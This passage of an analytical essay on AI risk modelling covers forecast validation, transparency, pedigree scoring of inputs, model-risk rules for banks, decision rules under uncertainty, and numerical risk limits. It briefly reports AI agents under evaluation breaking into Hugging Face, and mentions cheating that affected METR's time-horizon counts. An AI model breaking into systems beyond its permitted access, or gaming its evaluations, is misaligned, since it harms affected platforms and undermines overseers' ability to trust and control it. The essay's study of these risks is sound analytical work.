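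It is hard to tell why the number of attacks changed, because AI improves while attackers and defenders adapt. Attacks can rise for reasons unrelated to any particular test score. If a risk model predicts that attacks will double and they stay level, the uplift estimate may be wrong, but it is also possible that defenders stopped half the attacks or that criminals have not started using the new systems yet. A developer who wants to keep the risk model can always choose one of the last two explanations.

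Preregistration helps only if it prevents a failed prediction from being explained away afterwards. The prediction should specify the data source, the date, the size of the effect and the result that would count as failure. It should also include the expected response of defenders, because the current models hold defences constant while the real figures reflect changes in them. *A Methodology* recommends recording the abilities of both the best closed models and the best freely available ones, because attackers can use them differently.

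### An attacker missing from the list

A single observed event may also be enough to show that a model has left something out. SaferAI's cyberattack scenarios all have human attackers, from amateurs to states. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*A Methodology* acknowledges that its selection favours historically common attacks, and gives an AI agent as an example of a new kind of actor. It argues that this bias may be justified over 12 months because new scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. One break-in doesn't refute that, since the claim is about shares of total damage and ordinary criminals still carry out a great many attacks.

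The incident does show that a list of only human attackers is incomplete, and it happened less than eight months after the method was published. Such an event does not fit well into the formula, because the formula starts from the number of people who want to commit a crime, whereas these agents had been given a test. Changing the success rates or adding more random draws would not account for them. The modeller has to add a new scenario and estimate its starting frequency from one past event.

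## Transparency, outside review and use in decisions

When a modeller adds a new kind of attacker after an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, outsiders can judge the change only if they can see both versions of the model and the reason for each new number. Outsiders were able to find several of the worst errors in AI timeline models only because the modellers had published enough to check.

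### What a checker needs to see

The code matters most, because a write-up describes what the modellers meant the program to do, which may differ from what it does. Nobody could have found the bug in the research-speed rule from the graphs alone. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal writes that the model's code is about 300 lines long and that the forecasters were open to criticism and helpful in correspondence.

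Reviewers also need the data in the form the modellers used, and a list of anything the modellers left out. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating, so a file with only the final figure would omit the decision that mattered most.

Each input to a model needs a source and a date. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead notes that some of the AI Futures Model's input data was from December 2025, and that he has since come to expect more investment in AI. A reader who knows this can suspect that the model's predicted dates are slightly too late.

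A record of changes is especially useful when the meaning of the output changes. Lifland and colleagues had implied that their forecasts allowed for events such as governments slowing AI down, but some of them had been assuming that no such events would occur. They now forecast dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. These dates are earlier than ones that allow for regulation, so a reader comparing the old and new forecasts could attribute a shift to new evidence when it came from the change in definition.

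With all this, an outsider can rerun the model. In 2020 Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, reran CovidSim from its released code and reproduced its main published results. His check showed that the code produced those numbers but did not test whether they were good forecasts.

### Grading the source of a number

A risk model may combine a measured test score with a guess about criminals, and readers can't tell from the output which inputs were measured and which were guessed. In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation to fix this, called NUSAP after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar, as in "52 thousand tonnes, plus or minus 15%". Assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the figure is, and pedigree is a set of scores for how people arrived at it.

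That figure comes from a study of solvent emissions from paint in the Netherlands by van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*. They scored the pedigree of each input on four criteria:

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Many direct measurements | Best available | Against independent measurements of the same thing |
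| 3 | Good measure | A few direct measurements | Reliable and widely accepted | Against independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, limited agreement | Against measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess | Preliminary | Weak or indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | None |

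An input's strength is its average score divided by 4. Sales of paint to home decorators scored 2.5, 3.5, 4 and 3, for a strength of 0.8. The assumed solvent content of imported paint scored 1, 2, 1.5 and 0, for a strength of 0.3.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues then plotted each input's strength against its share of the variance in the result. The most worrying inputs are both weak and influential, and in the Dutch study the worst was the solvent content of imported paint. A weak input matters little if it hardly affects the result, and a strong input with a large effect may reflect real variation in the world.

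The same method works on the toy forecast of an AI milestone from the section on sensitivity analysis. These pedigree scores are only illustrative:

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength | Total share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, d | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.56 | 35% |
| Doublings needed, n | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 68% |

METR has measured time horizons on real tasks, but nobody has observed the horizon at which AI can replace programmers. That second input has more influence on the forecast but a weaker source, and readers could not tell this from the forecast or its range.

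Averaging the scores can hide a serious gap. Some of the Dutch sales figures scored 0 for validation and still had a strength of 0.7. An estimate of catastrophe that nobody can validate could reach 0.75 by scoring 4 on everything else, so a modeller should publish the separate scores. The scores are also matters of opinion. When 19 experts graded inputs to a Dutch energy model, van der Sluijs and colleagues kept each expert's scores because they regarded disagreement as part of the uncertainty. They also warn that a poorly understood input may seem unimportant only because the model represents it badly.

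Reviewers of one set of Dutch environmental forecasts graded the assumptions as well as the numbers. They asked whether other experts would have made the same assumption, whether there were alternatives, and whether a lack of time or money had forced the choice. SaferAI used language models in place of human experts to save money, a choice that would score badly on the last question. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes the goal of NUSAP as a more disciplined appraisal of the knowledge behind a number. The scores don't show how far the number is from the truth or how much to widen its range.

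### Principles for modellers and a rule for banks

Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), including Ravetz and van der Sluijs, published the manifesto *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* in *Nature* during the first months of Covid-19. The 22 signatories ask modellers to vary all their uncertain assumptions together, avoid needless complexity, match the model to its purpose and be open about the values in it, consider the effects of publishing a number, and admit what they don't know.

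Their example of needless complexity is a model of the Yucca Mountain waste repository. It had 286 sub-models and had to predict safety over a million years, but the time water would take to seep down to the repository was uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Their example of false precision is the forecast of 510,000 British deaths from Covid-19 if the government did nothing. When the modellers varied just one parameter, the forecast ranged from 410,000 to 550,000.

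According to the manifesto, politicians also should not use a model to avoid responsibility for a decision, and experts should sometimes reply that a question has no numerical answer. Saltelli told UOC (2020), the Open University of Catalonia's news service, that he had expected more criticism from modellers, since many are committed to building ever larger models that become too slow to study. However, modellers can easily agree with the principles because nobody checks whether they follow them.

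Banks have had more formal guidance since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and another American regulator told them to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence, and a review can fail if any one of these is missing. titotal had the competence and no obligations to the *AI 2027* forecasters, but his review had influence only because they chose to listen. A safety team inside an AI company may have the competence and access but no power to delay a product.

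The current version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, dated 17 April 2026, still calls for effective challenge by reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. But it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

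The guidance also covers cases where someone needs a model's output before anyone has validated it, which AI risk modellers face all the time. A bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider restricting the model's use. For models that rely heavily on expert judgement, the guidance suggests comparing the output with real outcomes to see how good the judgement was. A bank can do that with loans within a few years. Without outcomes to compare, validating an AI risk model depends more heavily on the independence of its reviewers.

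### Paid critics and adjustable models

One way to attract independent reviewers is to pay them. The AI Futures Project advertised rewards for criticism of its 2025 timeline model because it expected the model to contain mistakes. It paid two critics $500 each, which was very little for corrections that moved the median by more than two years. It was also little for the work involved, which titotal did in his spare time.

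Software companies pay people who report flaws, but they can test whether a reported flaw is real, while nobody can yet show that an assumption about 2030 is wrong. The AI Futures Project also decided itself which of titotal's criticisms to accept. A fairer scheme would have an outside judge make that decision and would base the payment on how much a correction changes the result, with an extra payment for critics who expose an unsupported assumption.

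Modellers can also let readers test assumptions. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where visitors can enter their own parameters into Tom Davidson's model. On the AI Futures Project's site, visitors can also test a small part of the model's structure by choosing whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, equally hard or harder.

These sites help two people find out why they disagree. If one gets 2028 and the other gets 2040, they can compare inputs and see which setting accounts for the gap. But visitors cannot add a cause that the modeller left out. Most will probably change one setting at a time, which has the drawbacks described earlier, and they can stop as soon as they get a date they like.

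### What modellers may have to withhold

Publishing every detail of a model is risky when the subject is an attack. A detailed model of biological terrorism shows at which step attackers most often fail and how much AI would help them with it. The modeller can publish the model's structure, the kinds of sources and the totals, and show the sensitive steps only to vetted reviewers. Readers then have to trust those reviewers, so it matters who chose them and whether they can publish their disagreements.

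Banks have a milder version of this problem when they buy a model from a company that keeps its code and data secret. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve still expects the bank to understand the model's design, data and performance, and to keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. That comparison can reveal faults in a credit model even when its code and data are secret. Reviewers can't make it for a model of catastrophe, so they need more access than a bank usually gets.

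Companies may also describe material as dangerous when it is only embarrassing or commercially valuable. METR at least disclosed the redactions in its report on Anthropic, so readers knew they had to take some of it on trust. Reviewers should always be free to disclose what kind of material is missing and whether it affects their conclusion.

### When a rough estimate is enough

How much scrutiny a model needs depends partly on the decision. Suppose an accident would cause a loss of 100, in whatever unit, and a safety measure that costs 10 would reduce the loss to 20. The measure saves 80 if the accident happens, so it is worth buying, on average, if:

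p × 80 > 10, or p > 12.5%

Here p is the chance of the accident. If experts' estimates run from 15% to 60%, they disagree by a factor of four but all support the measure, so more research on the probability would waste money. If the estimates run from 1% to 30%, some experts support the measure and others oppose it, and the model leaves the decision unresolved.

Even then, a better estimate has limited value. Suppose every value of p between 1% and 30% is equally likely. The average is 15.5%, so buying the measure gains 0.155 × 80 − 10, or 2.4. Someone who knew p exactly would buy only when it was above 12.5%, which would gain 4.2 on average. Knowing p is therefore worth 1.8, and a study that costs more isn't worth commissioning for this decision alone.

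The break-even point is also an estimate. If the measure reduces the loss only to 50, it saves 50 instead of 80, and the break-even probability rises to 20%. Estimates from 15% to 60% then fall on both sides of that point, so they no longer determine whether to adopt the measure. A modeller who has spent months estimating the probability may do better to study how well the measure works, which is sometimes testable.

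If the model gives only a lower bound, a bound of 15% still justifies the measure, but a bound of 5% doesn't justify rejecting it.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Sometimes people cannot agree even on a range. Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out a method for such cases called robust decision making.

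In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed policy and look for futures in which it fails, whereas they usually start with a forecast and look for the best policy under it. They test the policy against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. A program then searches for conditions that the failures share. The analysts change the policy to deal with those conditions, test it again, and show the decision-makers what they would give up for the extra protection.

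Lempert and colleagues used the method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan tended to fail when the climate became drier, climate change harmed imported supplies, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could identify this weakness without agreeing on the probability of a drier climate. It then had to decide whether the combination was plausible enough to prepare for.

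Analysts often compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available choice would have been. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Take the accident again, with a chance somewhere between 1% and 30%, and add a cheaper measure that costs 2 and reduces the loss to 60. These are the average costs, including any loss:

| Policy | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 30% | Largest regret |
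|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 | 30 | 14.0 |
| Cheaper measure | 2.6 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Full measure | 10.2 | 16 | 9.2 |

The rule selects the cheaper measure because it is never a very bad choice, though it is not the best one at either end of the range of probabilities. Using the rule did not require anyone to say which probabilities were more likely.

However, the ends of the range now determine the answer. If someone persuades the group to consider a chance of 60%, the cheaper measure's largest regret rises to 16 while the full measure's stays at 9.2, so the rule switches to the full measure even if the 60% is far-fetched. Robust decision making is less sensitive to the extremes because it considers the whole set of futures instead of only the worst, but someone still has to choose which futures to include, and the runs still use a model. If every run assumes that attackers are human,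 the search will not find a policy's weakness against AI agents.

Supporters of these methods have proposed using them for AI governance. One proposal starts with an agent-based model of governments, companies and users. Analysts would search it for policies that do well on several goals, such as safety and innovation, and then look for the conditions under which those policies fail. The proposal is still only an outline, and its results would depend on behavioural rules that are hard to validate.

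A policy that adapts may be easier to defend. A government could fund monitoring now and tighten its rules only if measured uplift passes a stated level, much as a water agency can start building a reservoir when the river falls below a certain flow. This works if the warning comes early enough for the government to act. Some people in AI policy doubt that a good compromise exists, because a plan that tries to prepare for both short and long timelines may do neither well. They argue that if advanced AI is three years away, the best plan is to work with the politicians now in office, and if it is thirty years away, the best plan is to build expertise and institutions.

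### Acting on a model nobody has validated

titotal objected to the use of the *AI 2027* model as well as to its code. In physics, he wrote, people want a model to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before they base decisions on it, and this one had neither. He declined to offer a model of his own, because he thought that precise yearly forecasts would make people overconfident. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and don't backfire badly if they turn out to be wrong.

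The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to a model is intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compared its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which armed forces find useful even though the games don't predict how a war would go. Lifland gives the example of a student deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. The student might estimate a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives before graduation and still decide to go. A student who refuses to consider the question is still relying on a forecast that such AI is far away.

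Lifland agrees with titotal about robust plans but finds the advice hard to apply. Extreme uncertainty could mean treating advanced AI as equally likely in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to AI company leaders who expect it within a few years. These two readings would lead to very different plans. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* takes a middle position, welcoming titotal's corrections but arguing that he sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

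The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from the record of similar events, from a well-tested theory, or from someone's judgement. They argued that AI extinction forecasts have to rely on judgement because there are no similar events and no such theory, and that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting events this rare. They worry that stating an opinion as a number makes it seem more authoritative than it is, and that governments may then impose burdensome restrictions. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

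Despite the tone of their disagreement, both sides want robust plans and neither fully trusts the models. The AI Futures Project is right that people who refuse to write down a forecast still rely on one when they make decisions. But a published forecast also reaches people who don't know about the modeler's doubts. Lifland, one of the model's main builders, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder when, by his account, the model's output was December 2028. Readers who relied on the model alone were using a date he thought was too early.

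The break-even calculation helps narrow the dispute. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. On the earlier scale, where the loss is 100, a measure that costs 0.1 and reduces the loss by 80 breaks even at a probability of 0.125%. Both medians are above that, so the eightfold difference between them doesn't affect whether the measure is worth taking.

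Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this reasoning would justify almost any measure, because a large enough loss makes up for any small probability. This objection is reasonable when nobody knows how well the measure works. If the measure prevents 1 instead of 80, the break-even probability rises from 0.125% to 10%, far above both medians. A model that gives a probability of catastrophe but no evidence of the measure's effectiveness is therefore a poor basis for a costly restriction. Much weaker evidence is enough for a cheap, reversible measure, or for one with other benefits, such as better cybersecurity.

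### Numerical limits in aviation, nuclear power and AI

Some industries use modelled probabilities to make binding decisions. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allowed an increase of 5 in 10 million. The commission's staff also use a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

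Aviation and nuclear regulators do not rely on probability alone. As Touzet and colleagues describe, they also require engineers to show that a design survives particular failures, however unlikely. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, and a reactor must keep its core cool after a major pipe breaks, even if a safety system also fails. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them, though engineers have used such methods to study new hazards such as lithium-ion battery fires.

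Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar mixture for AI. In one possible system, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They argue that the probability of the most severe risks must be zero and that developers should have to prove it, though they accept that nobody can yet do this for current AI systems. This standard is stricter than aviation's. A more achievable first step would be to copy the rule about engines and require developers to show that any one safeguard can fail without letting a serious attack through.

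AI companies mostly set their limits in words. Jackson and colleagues compared companies' published thresholds for cyber risk in January 2026. Microsoft's refer to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with little skill, and OpenAI's to removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Magic, a smaller company, is more specific. One of its tests is whether its AI makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws. Two evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results show meaningful uplift. Jackson and colleagues therefore want quantitative thresholds that account for uncertainty.

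A numerical risk limit would still leave disputes about how to apply it. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of a particular disaster each year, and a developer's model gives a central estimate of 1 in 20,000 with a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. The central estimate is within the limit but the upper end of the range is not, so the regulator has to specify in advance which one counts. If the upper end counts, developers will have a reason to narrow their ranges by holding uncertain inputs constant. The regulator must also specify whether the limit applies to each system or to the whole industry, because ten developers who each just meet it would together create an annual risk of about 1 in 1,000.

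The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets no such number. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should identify large-scale risks, model them and estimate their probability and severity, but the estimate can be a verbal rating. Developers define their own levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must allow a safety margin and normally have to bring in independent evaluators. They send a full report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where the public needs one, publish a summary that can leave out sensitive details.

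The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold determines which developers have the extra duties, but it doesn't limit how much risk they are allowed to create.

The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the AI Act duties it covers are binding. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

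These powers are stronger than those American bank regulators claim under their guidance on models. But under the code, the AI Office starts from limits that the developer chose, whereas an aviation regulator can set the limits a manufacturer must meet. The Office will find it easier to show that a company broke its own rules than that the rules were too lax.
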